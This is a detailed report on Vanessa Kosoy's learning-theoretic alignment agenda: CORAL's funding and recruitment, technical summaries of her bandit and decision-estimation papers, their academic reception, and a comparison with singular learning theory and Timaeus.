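In the 2025 proposal, Kosoy expected to do most of the mentoring herself. She promised weekly video calls, about 13 over three months, and said she would be available for written questions in between, much as she had been at MATS. One call can serve four people almost as easily as two, but each additional project means more drafts to read and proofs to check. The two-week workshop would have given participants far more of her time than the calls, and it would have interrupted her research.

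Kosoy had plenty of other work. On her GreaterWrong profile, *Vanessa Kosoy*, she describes herself as research lead at CORAL, director of AI research at ALTER, and a doctoral student at the Technion. Her doctoral research is the same as her work for CORAL and ALTER, but she also published papers in April and June 2025, and by July she was working with Jean-Marie Droz on one of the listed project topics.

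Of the five MATS scholars who worked with Kosoy, or probably did, one, Szucs, took a job on the agenda and stayed for at most about two years. At the same rate, a programme with two to four places a year would produce one hire every 15 to 30 months. If each stayed as long as Szucs, only one or two would be at work at any time. These figures depend on a single hire and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Still, they suggest that the group would have to keep people longer, or find more mentors, to grow much beyond its present size.

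Fourteen participants in SPAR, another mentorship programme, built a simple infra-Bayesian agent in software in a project outside CORAL. Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago supervised them. The group was more than twice as large as the number of people Kosoy is known to have mentored at MATS and PIBBSS together. Their paper is *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026). They cited Gelb's introduction for the project's motivation, so her text had reached some new researchers within months.

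Their program must handle credal sets that contain infinitely many probability distributions. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5. The expected payoff of a bet changes linearly with that chance, so its lowest value is at one end of the range. A bet that pays 1 for heads is worth at least 0.2, and one that pays 1 for tails is worth at least 0.5. The program therefore needs to store only the two end points. When the agent observes something, the update turns straight lines into straight lines and creates no new end points, which keeps the calculation manageable.

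Aryal and colleagues tested the agent on a decision problem in which it had no justified probabilities for some outcomes. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of conventional learning agents, and it made the better choice in Newcomb's problem. However, the agent was designed to maximise its worst case, so it should do well on that measure, and it did not have to plan through a changing series of states. The experiment is therefore mainly useful for showing that the theory can run on a computer. A workshop at a reinforcement-learning conference accepted the paper, so the project also gave its participants a paper to list on their academic CVs.

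Software is probably easier to divide among 14 people than a proof. One person can write the agent while others write the test environments or the conventional agents for comparison, and a mentor can learn a lot by running the code. Kosoy's projects more often call for new definitions and theorems, so someone who knows the theory well must judge whether the definitions are useful and read the proofs line by line. Appel could do this, and Szucs had begun to teach before he left. When a recruit like Szucs leaves, the agenda also loses a possible supervisor for later recruits.

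## CORAL, its funding and its unfilled third post

When Szucs left the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) in 2025, two researchers remained, Appel and Kosoy, who leads the group. Kosoy publicly asked for money to hire a third and received none. Larger funders are now paying for the group until about the end of 2027, but neither CORAL nor ALTER is known to have announced a new researcher.

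### From a job at ALTER to a separate group

CORAL grew out of ALTER's attempts to hire mathematicians for Kosoy. The first step away from ALTER was the American project hosted by Ashgro, which ALTER intended to fund learning theory outside Israel. The project hired Szucs and later Appel. In July 2025 ALTER reported that Kosoy's team was now a separate organisation, with its own website and "new and additional support".

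ALTER did not explain the split, but funding was probably part of the reason. ALTER had just received grants from Open Philanthropy (a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving) and from donors at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). It could spend them only on AI policy, which had become its main work, so a mathematician on its payroll would have needed separate funding. Contracts with ARIA, the British government funding body, and with the research organisation RAND left ALTER with some unrestricted funds for its other projects. The ARIA contract was presumably the one for Kosoy's research, which would mean that this research helped fund ALTER's other work.

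In mid-2026 ALTER called Kosoy's work "substantively separate", but it was still doing some of CORAL's administration. Kosoy's salary also still went through ALTER, which saves CORAL, a group of two mathematicians, from having to run a payroll.

Few people have worked at CORAL. Besides Kosoy, Appel and Szucs, Brittany Gelb worked there on her introduction, though Kosoy's description of the team did not include her. Jean-Marie Droz collaborated on a paper, and Matthias Mayer was Kosoy's PIBBSS fellow, but neither is known to have had a job at CORAL. At the end of 2025, ALTER wrote that Kosoy was working "with several others" but did not name them. No one is known to have joined or left in 2026.

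### Who paid for the work

In her appeal for a third researcher, Kosoy wrote that the group had spent about $400,000 in the past year. Its funding had come from ARIA, SFF and a donor lottery. She also named MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund as sources, but their money had gone to her personally.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | LTFF | $100,000 | Kosoy | Two years of her salary |
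| Promised by June 2023 | Donor lottery managed by Effective Ventures | Unknown | The group, through the Ashgro project | Hiring a researcher |
| Announced December 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | $316,900 | ALTER | Learning theory and mathematical alignment |
| Announced December 2023 | SFF | $23,000 | ALTER | General expenses, then learning theory |
| By January 2025, since closed | ARIA | Unknown | ALTER, with Kosoy as project lead | Theory for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme |
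| Unknown | MIRI | Unknown | Kosoy | Unknown |
| Until about the end of 2027 | ARIA or the UK's AI Security Institute, and Open Philanthropy | Unknown | CORAL, with Kosoy's salary paid through ALTER | Kosoy and her research team |

ALTER reported the Lightspeed and SFF grants as a single SFF award of $339,900, which probably explains why Kosoy did not list Lightspeed separately. The EA Forum page about ALTER gives the same Lightspeed figure, but ALTER's director, David Manheim, last edited it, so it is weak independent confirmation. ARIA lists Kosoy's project as "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety" without stating its value.

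The three known amounts add up to $439,900, enough for about 13 months at the spending rate Kosoy reported. The LTFF grant came to $50,000 a year, $10,000 less than the lowest salary in ALTER's 2022 job advertisement, although Kosoy also had income from MIRI.

ALTER could spend the Lightspeed grant only on learning theory and related mathematics, whereas SFF's smaller grant was meant first for general expenses. In December 2023 ALTER was still deciding how to divide the combined award between projects, and it was considering a recommendation to give some of the Lightspeed money to the Ashgro project. Several organisations might have had to agree before a candidate could find out who would employ them, in which country and for how long.

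### The request for a third researcher

Kosoy posted her request on Manifund, a website where projects publicly seek donations. The request is undated, but she evidently wrote it after Szucs left, and it had closed without funding by March 2026. She probably wrote it in 2025, because she had spent LTFF money within the previous year, and the two-year grant would have run out around the beginning of 2025 unless it started late or she received another.

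She wanted to hire a researcher, train them, and work with them on new papers. The money would cover about a year of salary, other employment costs, administration and travel to conferences. Two of the proposed subjects, metacognitive agents and games between several learners, were already in her plans for trainees. The third was compositional learning theory, which she and Appel had begun working on by July 2025.

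A compositional theory would explain how a learner can use the fact that complicated things are made of simpler parts. Suppose a learner wants to predict the output of a machine with ten dials, each with four positions. There are 4¹⁰ possible settings, more than a million. If their outputs are unrelated, the learner has to see nearly all of them. But if the output is the sum of a separate effect from each dial, there are only 40 effects to learn. Real regularities are rarely this simple, and learners are not told in advance what the parts are. Kosoy hoped that a general theory would show how learners can use exponentially less data and computing time, and that it might explain why deep learning generalises as well as it does. It might also lead to algorithms that compete with deep learning and have stronger guarantees. Academic learning theorists are interested in deep learning too, so this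 subject was probably more likely to attract one of them than infra-Bayesian physicalism.

Kosoy gave three ways the project could fail:

1. She might not find a suitable researcher.
2. She might hire someone who turned out not to be skilled enough.
3. The chosen line of research might be largely unsuccessful.

ALTER's experience with its prize and its first hire made the first two risks believable. Her list did not include the risk that a good researcher would leave, as Szucs had done. That risk matters more with a one-year post, because training takes up much of the year and leaves the group little time to benefit from it.

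The request raised nothing and drew no comments, so it is unclear why it failed. Donors may have doubted the research, thought that larger funders should pay for it, or never seen the request. Kosoy and Appel had a published record, but donors would have been paying for a third researcher who was still unknown, which was an unusual weakness for this type of fundraising.

It is also unclear whether the lack of Manifund money still matters. ALTER said the funding that runs until about the end of 2027 covers Kosoy's research team as well as her salary, but did not say whether that includes a third post. If it does, the group's difficulty is once again finding someone suitable.

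### Short grants and academic careers

When a fixed-term grant ends, an employee of a group like CORAL can lose their job, while a professor with a permanent post loses money for students, equipment or research time but still has a salary. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, and 16 have leaders at universities. Kosoy was one of the other six leaders.

A one-year post is particularly unattractive to anyone who could get a university job. A new researcher who spent four months learning the theory and the last four looking for another job would have only four months for the research that is supposed to help them get it. Even Kosoy's bandit results took years, so her employee might well have had nothing to show a hiring committee when the year ended. A postdoctoral position of two or three years would have carried less risk.

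The current funding is an improvement, but the later a recruit joins, the less of it remains. Someone who joined in October 2026 could count on about 15 months of funding, and someone who joined in the summer of 2027 on about six. CORAL would do better to advertise a new post at the start of a grant than to wait until its existing researchers need help.

There is little direct evidence that a funding shortage has caused the group to lose any particular researcher. Money was only part of the problem with Vadim Weinstein's appointment, and it is not known to have contributed to Szucs's departure. People deterred by insecure funding are hard to count because most of them never apply.

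Kosoy could avoid part of the problem by paying professors or their students to work on the agenda part-time, as commenters had suggested to ALTER in 2022. CORAL would need less money per person, and nobody would have to give up tenure. But these researchers would also have to please their departments, and Kosoy would have less control over which problems they chose. She would also have to interest them in the work first.

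### What the funders were looking for

ARIA has given the clearest account of what it wanted from theorists. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to use AI agents to model important systems and check that they are safe. Engineers therefore need a precise language for describing a system and its safety conditions, and a way to write a proof that a program controlling the system will meet those conditions. ARIA asked the theorists for the mathematics behind such a language, in a form that computers could use in practice.

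Imprecise probability was one of the fields ARIA recruited from, and its connection with Kosoy's work is fairly direct. Suppose engineers know only that each of three power lines has between a 0.1 and a 0.3 percent chance of failing tomorrow, and they want the chance of any failure to be below 1 percent. The three chances add up to at most 0.9 percent, so the condition is met whatever the exact figures are, even if one failure makes another more likely. A credal set describes this type of partial knowledge, and applying the worst-case rule to it gives a guarantee. ARIA called the general approach sound over-approximation, meaning that the model must include every possibility the real system has, though it may include others.

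ARIA was therefore funding a part of its own programme. It wanted the theorists' combined work to lead to a dissertation-length definition of the new languages. Kosoy wanted a theory of agents that would eventually include human values. The two aims overlap enough to explain the grant, but ARIA's support did not mean it endorsed Kosoy's whole agenda.

ARIA now marks Kosoy's project and six of the other theory projects as closed, perhaps only because their contracts have ended. ALTER mentions "AISI / ARIA" funding until 2027, which suggests that some British government money has continued. This may refer to the Alignment Project, an international fund that the AI Security Institute (AISI) runs and ARIA helps to finance. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the first 60 projects, none of them CORAL's. Reviewers judged applications on relevance, feasibility,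 innovation, actionability and the capability of the team. The last criterion is difficult for a group seeking money to hire someone it has not yet found.

AISI's *Learning Theory* gives a reason for funding the wider field. A model may do well on its training task and still behave dangerously when conditions change or somebody deliberately looks for an input that makes it fail. AISI hopes that a better understanding of training will give developers ways to prevent this. Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, theoretical computer scientists who advise the Alignment Project, make a related case for provable guarantees. In a statement published by AISI, Goldwasser argues that they are needed because AI is an attractive target for attackers. Lincoln argues that solutions have to withstand optimisation pressure, meaning a powerful search for any weakness. Tests can miss an input that a determined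 attacker finds, but a proof would cover it if its assumptions held, as in Kosoy's comparison with cryptography.

The LTFF's reasons for supporting Kosoy are less clear, but she received her grant when funding was tight. Bergal (2023) wrote in *April 2023*, the fund's report on its grants, that the LTFF had raised its standards at the end of 2022 because less money was available for projects of this type. Under the new standard, the fund would have rejected 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier in 2022. Applications had also risen from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. If the fund assessed Kosoy under the new standard, her salary grant suggests that it rated her work fairly highly. Lightspeed, SFF, MIRI and Open Philanthropy are not known to have published comparable reasons for their grants to her or her group.

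### AI systems that prove theorems

Neither Kosoy nor any of CORAL's funders is known to have said in 2026 whether AI systems that prove theorems have changed the need for human recruits. ARIA has come closest, through changes to its programme. It cancelled a planned £18 million award to a non-profit that would have developed the programme's machine learning, and decided to concentrate on mathematical tools for assurance and their use in cybersecurity. ARIA said it was responding to the rapid advance of frontier AI, and that its existing theorists' contracts would not change.

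ARIA always expected its theorists to define languages that teams of people would use first and AI systems would use later. Under this plan, mathematicians are needed most at the beginning, to decide what the symbols mean and what counts as safe. CORAL mostly does this kind of work. But ARIA did not say whether an AI system could help design the languages as well as use them. If it could, two experienced researchers might get through more of the agenda without a third, though they would still have to check its output.

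## Contact with academic learning theory

Learning theorists have accepted some of the agenda's mathematics for publication, but there is little sign that they have started working on it themselves. Kosoy earned a master's degree and began a doctorate with research she was already doing for alignment. She has also published a journal paper and two papers at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), a leading venue in the field. Her only co-author on the three papers was Alexander Appel.

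### Kosoy's degrees and the bandit paper

Kosoy started alignment research around 2015, according to AXRP, so her agenda was well under way before she took it to a university. She wrote her master's thesis at the Hebrew University under Shai Shalev-Shwartz, a prominent learning theorist, and posted it in May 2024. She then joined Shay Moran's group at the Technion as a doctoral student. Her research there is also her work for CORAL and ALTER, so she can build an academic record without taking time away from the agenda. Someone in a one-year post at CORAL would find that much harder.

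The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) published an abridged version of the thesis in July 2025. Kosoy thanks Shalev-Shwartz in it for his advice, especially for emphasising the need for examples. One of her examples is about traffic lights.

Suppose the residents of a district drive to either the beach or the cinema in the evening, and a main road crosses both routes. The average number of outings is steady, but nobody can predict how people will divide between the two destinations. If each crossing has a 60-second cycle, a driver whose light is red for *r* seconds has an *r*/60 chance of stopping and then waits *r*/2 seconds on average, so the expected wait is *r*²/120 seconds.

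If every light is red for 30 seconds, each crossing adds a 7.5-second wait. One resident and one main-road driver, who passes both crossings, wait 22.5 seconds in total, wherever the resident goes. If the city shortens the beach drivers' red light to 20 seconds and lengthens the cinema drivers' to 40, the total falls to 20 seconds when the resident goes to the beach but rises to 30 when the resident goes to the cinema, so this plan's worst case is worse.

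A 40-second red light on both residents' routes is better still, at 20 seconds in either case, but only if there are as many main-road drivers as residents. If there were four residents for every main-road driver, the best red light for residents would last 20 seconds. The city has to learn these numbers from the traffic, while the choice between beach and cinema stays unpredictable.

Standard bandit theory does not cover this problem. The stochastic version assumes a fixed distribution of outcomes for each setting of the lights. The adversarial version requires either a limited number of settings or a reward that varies regularly with them, but drivers may change their habits abruptly when a light's setting passes some threshold. Kosoy proved that the city can still learn, with regret against the setting with the best worst case growing roughly like √*N* over *N* days.

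Her bound contains two quantities with no counterpart in the classical theory, and she showed in the thesis that some dependence on them is unavoidable. One, which she calls the sine, depends on the angle at which a hypothesis cuts through the space of possible outcomes. For example, if the outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and the hypothesis is a straight line through the centre, moving the line by 0.005 barely changes the length of the segment inside the disc. If the line passes 0.99 from the centre, the segment is about 0.28 long, and moving the line outwards by the same amount shortens it to 0.20. A learner who knows the line only approximately therefore has a much poorer idea of the worst possible outcome when the line is near the edge.

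Kosoy ended the paper with five directions for further research. One concerned her bound, which in the classical special case grew with the square of the number of unknown parameters, although a linear bound was already known. Others were to find an efficient algorithm and to extend the theory to reinforcement learning. These problems were well defined and appeared in a journal that learning theorists read, so outsiders had a good opportunity to contribute, but the known progress has come from her own group.

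### The COLT paper and the decision-estimation coefficient

Appel presented the first COLT paper in mid-2025. He and Kosoy extended what they regard as the most general known account of regret bounds for bandits and reinforcement learning, a theory by Dylan Foster and his colleagues. Its central idea is the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much regret an agent must risk per round while it is unsure which model of the world is true.

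The agent has a current estimate of the world and a plan, which gives the probability of each action. Some models differ so little from the estimate on those actions that the agent would struggle to tell them apart. The coefficient is the largest regret the agent could suffer under any of these lookalike models, once it has chosen the plan that makes this figure as small as possible:

Coefficient at ε = minimum over plans of the maximum over lookalike models of (best expected reward − expected reward of the plan)

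A model is a lookalike if its squared distance from the estimate, averaged over the actions in the plan, is at most ε². Foster and his colleagues use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

Suppose arm A always pays 0.5, while arm B pays either 0 every time or 1 every time. The agent estimates that B pays 0, and ε is 0.1. If the agent never tries B, the model in which B pays 1 predicts the same observations as the estimate, and the agent could be losing 0.5 a round. If it tries B slightly more than 1 percent of the time, the average squared distance rises above ε², which excludes that model. The agent then loses about 0.005 a round if B does pay nothing, so the coefficient is about 0.005. With 1,000 arms like B, of which at most one pays, the agent cannot try each 1 percent of the time, and the coefficient is 0.5.

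In Appel and Kosoy's version, each model assigns every action a convex set of distributions over outcomes, and an adversary picks one from the set on every round. They therefore had to change the definition of a lookalike. If the agent estimates that an arm pays out half the time, and a model allows any probability from 0.4 to 0.6, then the model could produce exactly what the agent expects. Appel and Kosoy measure only how far the estimate lies outside the model's set, which is zero here. They also calculate the plan's expected reward from the agent's estimate, because the model's worst case may never happen.

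The sharp cut-off at ε² caused another difficulty, since they could not prove a guarantee for models that lay beyond it. They made the cut-off gradual, so that a model at twice the permitted squared distance counts at half weight. They call the result the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, and it gives an upper bound on regret over *T* rounds:

Regret ≤ 2*T* × (fuzzy coefficient at ε) + (allowance for over-optimistic estimates) + 2*T*δ

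Here δ is a small chance of failure that the agent accepts, and ε² is a limit on the total error of its estimates, divided by *T*. Over-optimism needs its own term because an estimate can be consistent with a true model and still be too high. For example, a model may correctly predict that an arm's reward is at least 0.7. If the reward is 0.8 and the agent keeps expecting 0.9, its estimate is too high but still consistent with the model.

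Appel and Kosoy produce the estimates with an imaginary prediction market. Each model has a bettor, and the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a model is true and the market's forecasts keep falling outside the model's set, its bettor steadily gains. The bettor's wealth can't exceed the total, so the forecasts can't stay wrong for long. An extra, pessimistic bettor gains when the market's forecasts of reward are too high. With 1,000 models and a finite number of outcomes, there is a 99 percent chance that the total squared error stays below about 12, however many rounds the agent plays.

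Appel and Kosoy also proved a lower bound, which no algorithm can beat, but it does not match the upper bound. If the fuzzy coefficient shrinks like √ε, the lower bound grows like *T*^(1/2) and the upper bound like *T*^(3/4), leaving aside the difficulty of estimation. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, the lower bound is 1,000 and the upper bound is about 32,000.

The two bounds are still close enough to distinguish learnable problems from unlearnable ones. Appel and Kosoy count a problem as learnable if regret grows no faster than *T* raised to some power below 1, such as *T*^0.9. An agent can achieve this if the fuzzy coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and good enough estimates are available. No algorithm can achieve it if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε.

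Appel and Kosoy then applied the theory to two problems that other papers had already studied. For the linear bandits in Kosoy's thesis, they reduced the dependence on the number of parameters from quadratic to linear, which dealt with one of her open questions before JMLR had published it. The other problem was reinforcement learning in which an adversary influences what happens after each action. An earlier bound by Tian and colleagues grew like *T*^(2/3) over *T* episodes, and they reduced this to √*T*. For a million episodes, the difference is a factor of ten, other things being equal. However, Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient.

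### How Kosoy and Appel reworded the work

Appel and Kosoy announced the COLT paper to forum readers under a different title, *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*. Their other academic papers also use different language from the forum posts about them.

| Topic | On the forums | In the academic paper |
|---|---|---|
| The thesis | Linear infra-Bayesian bandits | Imprecise bandits, which later papers call robust bandits |
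| Appel and Kosoy's estimator | Closely related to Garrabrant induction | An imitation of a prediction market |
| Reasons for the COLT 2025 paper | Evidence that infra-Bayesianism is on the right path | Household robots, self-driving cars and investment portfolios |
| Reasons for Kosoy's COLT 2026 paper | A step towards a theory of compositional learning | Recommendation algorithms, lossless compression and systems with several possible next states |

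Garrabrant induction is another name for MIRI's logical induction. Appel and Kosoy told forum readers that the link between the two theories was remarkable and encouraging. In the paper, they cite the earlier work only as an inspiration, and readers need no prior knowledge of either theory.

Some of the new terms are also more accurate. Kosoy explained in *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits* that she avoided "infra-Bayesian" in the thesis title because her guarantee covers the worst case over all hypotheses, so it is not Bayesian in any meaningful sense. "Robust" was already the usual academic word for decision processes with an adversary. The acknowledgements in both papers name MIRI, so neither author hid the connection with alignment. But a learning theorist who enjoyed the COLT paper would not have learned from its main text that an alignment programme needed people to continue the work.

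Kosoy's second COLT paper, *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2026), studies a learner that may give several answers at once. Suppose the learner recommends a shortlist of films to each customer. The shortlist is correct if it contains the film the customer chooses and no film that the true hypothesis rules out for that customer, so a long list is not automatically safe. For every class of hypotheses, the number of mistakes the best possible learner makes over *N* customers is, up to logarithmic factors, either bounded, about √*N*, or proportional to *N*. For 10,000 customers, the middle case means about 100 mistakes.

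In the comments on *Paper: Ambiguous Online Learning*, a reader asked why someone trying to solve alignment should be interested in this work. The reader suspected that so few people did anything similar partly because Kosoy's technical posts did not explain why it was necessary. Kosoy answered that she had linked to the relevant part of her agenda and added a short summary. She wanted a way to build a model of the world one part at a time, which required a definition of an incomplete model that did not depend on a particular reward.

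She also told forum readers that the approach had so far made little progress towards efficient algorithms, and that she was more optimistic about other approaches. COLT still accepted the paper, reasonably, since its referees had to judge it as learning theory. Acceptance by a leading conference is therefore weak evidence that a result has advanced the alignment agenda.

### A paper that states the alignment motive

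In October 2026 Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak took a different approach in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. The first sentence of the introduction is about preventing a superintelligence from pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. The paper then argues that alignment is largely a learning problem and requires efficient learners that can cope without realizability. It keeps the academic term "robust bandits", so a learning theorist can follow the mathematics and also see why Kosoy and Pathak want it.

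The paper lists Pathak's affiliation as CORAL. He is the first new researcher to appear there since Szucs left in 2025. CORAL does not seem to have announced his arrival, and it is unclear whether he has the third post that Kosoy had sought money for.

They took up another open question from the JMLR paper, whether a learner could achieve low regret in reasonable computing time. Their simplest algorithm plays one arm for a block of *n* rounds and averages the outcomes, because a single outcome is too noisy to reveal which averages the adversary can produce. The error in the average shrinks like 1/√*n*. The algorithm keeps a region of averages treated as possible, enlarges it when a new average falls outside, and picks the arm with the best worst case within the region.

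Longer blocks give more accurate averages, but the learner wastes more rounds if it has picked a bad arm. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret over *T* rounds is

*n* + *T*/√*n*.

For a million rounds, blocks of 10,000 give 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000. Kosoy and Pathak's main algorithm improves the growth rate from *T*^(2/3) to √*T* and runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size and the number of rounds. It works if the arms and outcomes each form a ball and the reward is linear. Kosoy and Pathak also showed that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so those probably have no efficient algorithm.

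In a review of her thesis work, Kosoy had guessed that nobody had found an efficient algorithm mainly because nobody had yet tried. The guess was right for the special case but too optimistic about the more general problem. Outside specialists in computational complexity might have found the general problem particularly interesting, and it required no knowledge of infradistributions.

### What academics have done with the work

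Academic researchers have supervised Kosoy, commented on her drafts and accepted her papers. Shalev-Shwartz supervised her, and the machine learning researcher Eran Malach commented on part of the JMLR paper. In January 2026, Chaim Even Zohar organised a talk she gave at the Technion on ambiguous online learning. The Technion is her own university, so the talk is weaker evidence of outside interest than an invitation from another theory group would be.

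Citations are a poor guide so far, because the papers are recent and no reliable count exists. Kosoy and Pathak cite the earlier bandit papers, but they belong to the group that wrote them. No learning theorist outside alignment is known to have built on the work, and neither Shalev-Shwartz nor Moran is known to have commented publicly on the agenda. nLab, a wiki for mathematicians, has had a short entry on infra-Bayesianism since at least May 2023, though this is evidence of only one person's interest.

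Some academics work on very similar questions. Kosoy and Pathak discuss a framework by Pour, Mansouri and Shai Ben-David in which each hypothesis allows a set of answers and the learner has to guess any one of them. On the forum, Kosoy had called a version with single answers easier and more natural than her own version with shortlists. Other researchers study "smoothed" adversaries, who must spread their choices out instead of concentrating them on a few bad cases. The distributions open to such an adversary form a credal set, so this work covers one special case of Kosoy's setting, except that its learners are given the set in advance and hers have to discover it.

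These researchers would be much easier to recruit than people who have to learn the subject from scratch. But similar work is not evidence that the agenda influenced them, and even citing it would not show that they had joined. Appel and Kosoy cite Foster and his colleagues throughout the COLT paper, which does not show that Foster recruited them. A theorist could likewise contribute a theorem to the agenda by improving one of Kosoy's bounds, and cite her, without ever thinking about alignment or helping to choose the next problem.

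The training programmes have not provided a link to universities either. None of the known MATS scholars appears to have joined an academic theory group, and Szucs left before publishing anything on the decision-estimation coefficient. Brittany Gelb was already a doctoral student at Rutgers when she worked on her introduction. Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago supervised the group that built an infra-Bayesian agent, but this was a SPAR project, not the work of a university theory group.

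Kosoy is the only member of an academic theory group known to be working on the agenda. She belongs to Moran's group, where nobody else appears to have taken up her problems.

### Journals or forums

By the end of 2025, LessWrong's list of posts on infra-Bayesianism had nearly 70 entries, including proofs, introductions and criticism. Kosoy and Appel had published two refereed papers by then, and the second COLT paper brought the total to three. The work appeared on forums first partly because they suited a theory that was still changing. Its authors could post a definition before they had a theorem, or report a failed attempt, as Szucs and harfe did with their logic.

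Forum posts also appear much sooner than journal or conference papers. Kosoy submitted her paper to JMLR in November 2024 and revised it the following April. JMLR published it in July, 14 months after she posted the thesis. The preprint of *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) was ready about a year before COLT published the paper. Preprints remove most of this delay for readers, but a recruit who needs a publication for a job application still has to wait.

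Forum readers can be useful critics. One found a counterexample to a conjecture in the agenda, and Matolcsi's objection that an agent might invent hidden copies of suffering led to a new version of infra-Bayesian physicalism. These discussions depended on readers who cared about what the mathematics was for. A referee at COLT would have had little reason to raise Matolcsi's objection.

Few forum readers can check a difficult proof. Under the announcement of the first COLT paper, one reader tried to restate the theory as a system for trading shares. Someone replied, correcting several points and noting that the description covered only how the agent makes estimates, not how it decides. Another reader asked for a more accessible explanation and was told to read the paper, which has its main results in the first 13 pages. The exchange was friendly but unlikely to lead to better bounds.

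Academic publication puts the work in front of people who could make such improvements. It also requires researchers to compare their results with existing ones and to define everything for readers who have not followed years of posts. For a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher, a COLT paper is valuable even if they later leave alignment, so it reduces the risk of joining a small group with short grants. The main drawback is that parts of the agenda without theorems, including its account of human values and the alignment protocol, are hard to publish this way. Researchers who need papers may drift towards the bandit problems that are easiest to finish.

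A paper like Kosoy and Pathak's is probably better for recruitment than a purely technical paper or a forum post, because it gives specialists both a problem to work on and a reason to care about it. Earlier papers mostly gave no such reason, and the forum posts mostly didn't reach specialists. There is no evidence yet that learning theorists will respond, since the paper came out only this month. It is also unclear whether referees would object to its opening about superintelligence.

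## Two comparison cases: singular learning theory and the UK's Alignment Project

Two other efforts to bring mathematicians into alignment through learning theory grew much faster than Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda (LTA). One is built on singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of statistics whose mathematics is also difficult. The other is the Alignment Project, a grant fund that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in 2025. Comparing them with the LTA helps show which explanations for its small numbers are plausible.

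### What the local learning coefficient measures

Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, developed SLT for models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions, as in neural networks. A simple example is the model *y* = *a* × *b* × *x*. If the true value of *y* is always 0, the model is correct whenever *a* or *b* is 0. The correct settings then form two crossing lines, whereas classical statistics assumes a single correct point.

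Watanabe's learning coefficient, λ, describes how quickly the set of nearly correct settings shrinks as the permitted error ε gets smaller. Apart from logarithmic factors,

Volume of settings with an error of at most ε ∝ ε^λ

Suppose *a* and *b* both lie between −1 and 1, and the error is (*ab*)². About 33 percent of the settings have an error of at most 0.01, and 5.6 percent have an error of at most 0.0001, so making the limit a hundred times stricter shrinks the set only about sixfold. If the error were *a*² + *b*², with one correct setting, the set would be a disc and shrink a hundredfold. The coefficient is ½ in the first case and 1 in the second, although both models have two parameters. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the same measure taken around one particular solution, such as the one a network reaches in training.

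A lower coefficient means a simpler solution, and the theory predicts how a learner trades simplicity against accuracy. After *n* examples, a Bayesian learner puts most of its weight on the type of solution that minimises

*n* × (average loss) + λ × ln *n*.

If one type has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 10, and another has a loss of 0.08 and a coefficient of 60, the learner favours the first until it has seen about 25,000 examples, then switches to the second. Switches like this matter for alignment because a network might acquire a dangerous tendency just as abruptly.

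Researchers can estimate the LLC of a real network by sampling parameter settings near the trained one, favouring those with low loss, and measuring how much higher the loss is on average than at the trained setting. They multiply this difference by *n*/ln *n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and an average rise of 0.02, the estimate is about 22.

### From workshops to Timaeus

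Alignment researchers began to organise around SLT in 2023. *Announcing Timaeus*, written by the founders of a non-profit set up that year, lists the first events: a conference on SLT and alignment in Berkeley in June and July, and a retreat in Amsterdam in September. A hackathon in Melbourne was planned for October and a conference in Oxford for November, along with online sessions where junior and independent researchers could present their work. The founders described research and research training as their main focus, and said they were also putting time into academic outreach.

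Daniel Murfet, the research director, was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who had worked on algebraic geometry, logic and mathematical physics before turning to statistical learning theory. Watanabe's theory relies on algebraic geometry to analyse shapes like the crossing lines, so Murfet already knew what is probably its hardest part. Jesse Hoogland, the executive director, had a master's degree in theoretical physics and had been a MATS scholar under another mentor. It is unclear how many people worked with Murfet in Melbourne.

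Murfet kept his university post for more than a year after Timaeus began. In early 2025 he gave up tenure to direct its research full-time. That January, Good Ventures had awarded Timaeus two grants totalling $1,557,000 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation (Good Ventures, *Timaeus*, 2025). This was nearly four times what CORAL spent in a year, although Good Ventures did not state how long the money was meant to last.

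*Timaeus is hiring researchers and engineers* advertised for research leads, scientists and engineers to start in April 2025, at salaries from 70,000 to 140,000 dollars. ALTER had offered up to 180,000 in 2022, so Timaeus did not attract people by paying more. It offered posts at different levels of seniority, while ALTER had looked for one mathematician who could work almost alone. The Good Ventures money would have covered one mid-range salary for about 15 years, before other costs. It is unclear how many people Timaeus hired, or how many it employed in 2026.

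Murfet and Hoogland also mentor scholars at MATS. According to MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, they look for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics, computer science or biology, and do not expect deep knowledge of SLT. Applicants for theoretical projects need research experience in a relevant field. Applicants for experimental projects need research experience in some field and practice in machine learning engineering. The mentors normally look for publications as evidence of ability. An applicant who does not meet Kosoy's requirement of original theorems might still qualify as an experimenter.

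Most projects combine theory with experiments. A scholar might try to predict how much harmful code in the training data it takes to make a model misbehave more generally, or prove that the sampling methods for estimating the LLC converge. Scholars usually work in a team with two to four others. They meet both mentors every week and speak to at least one of them individually every other week. Kosoy's MATS scholars had one group call a week with a single mentor.

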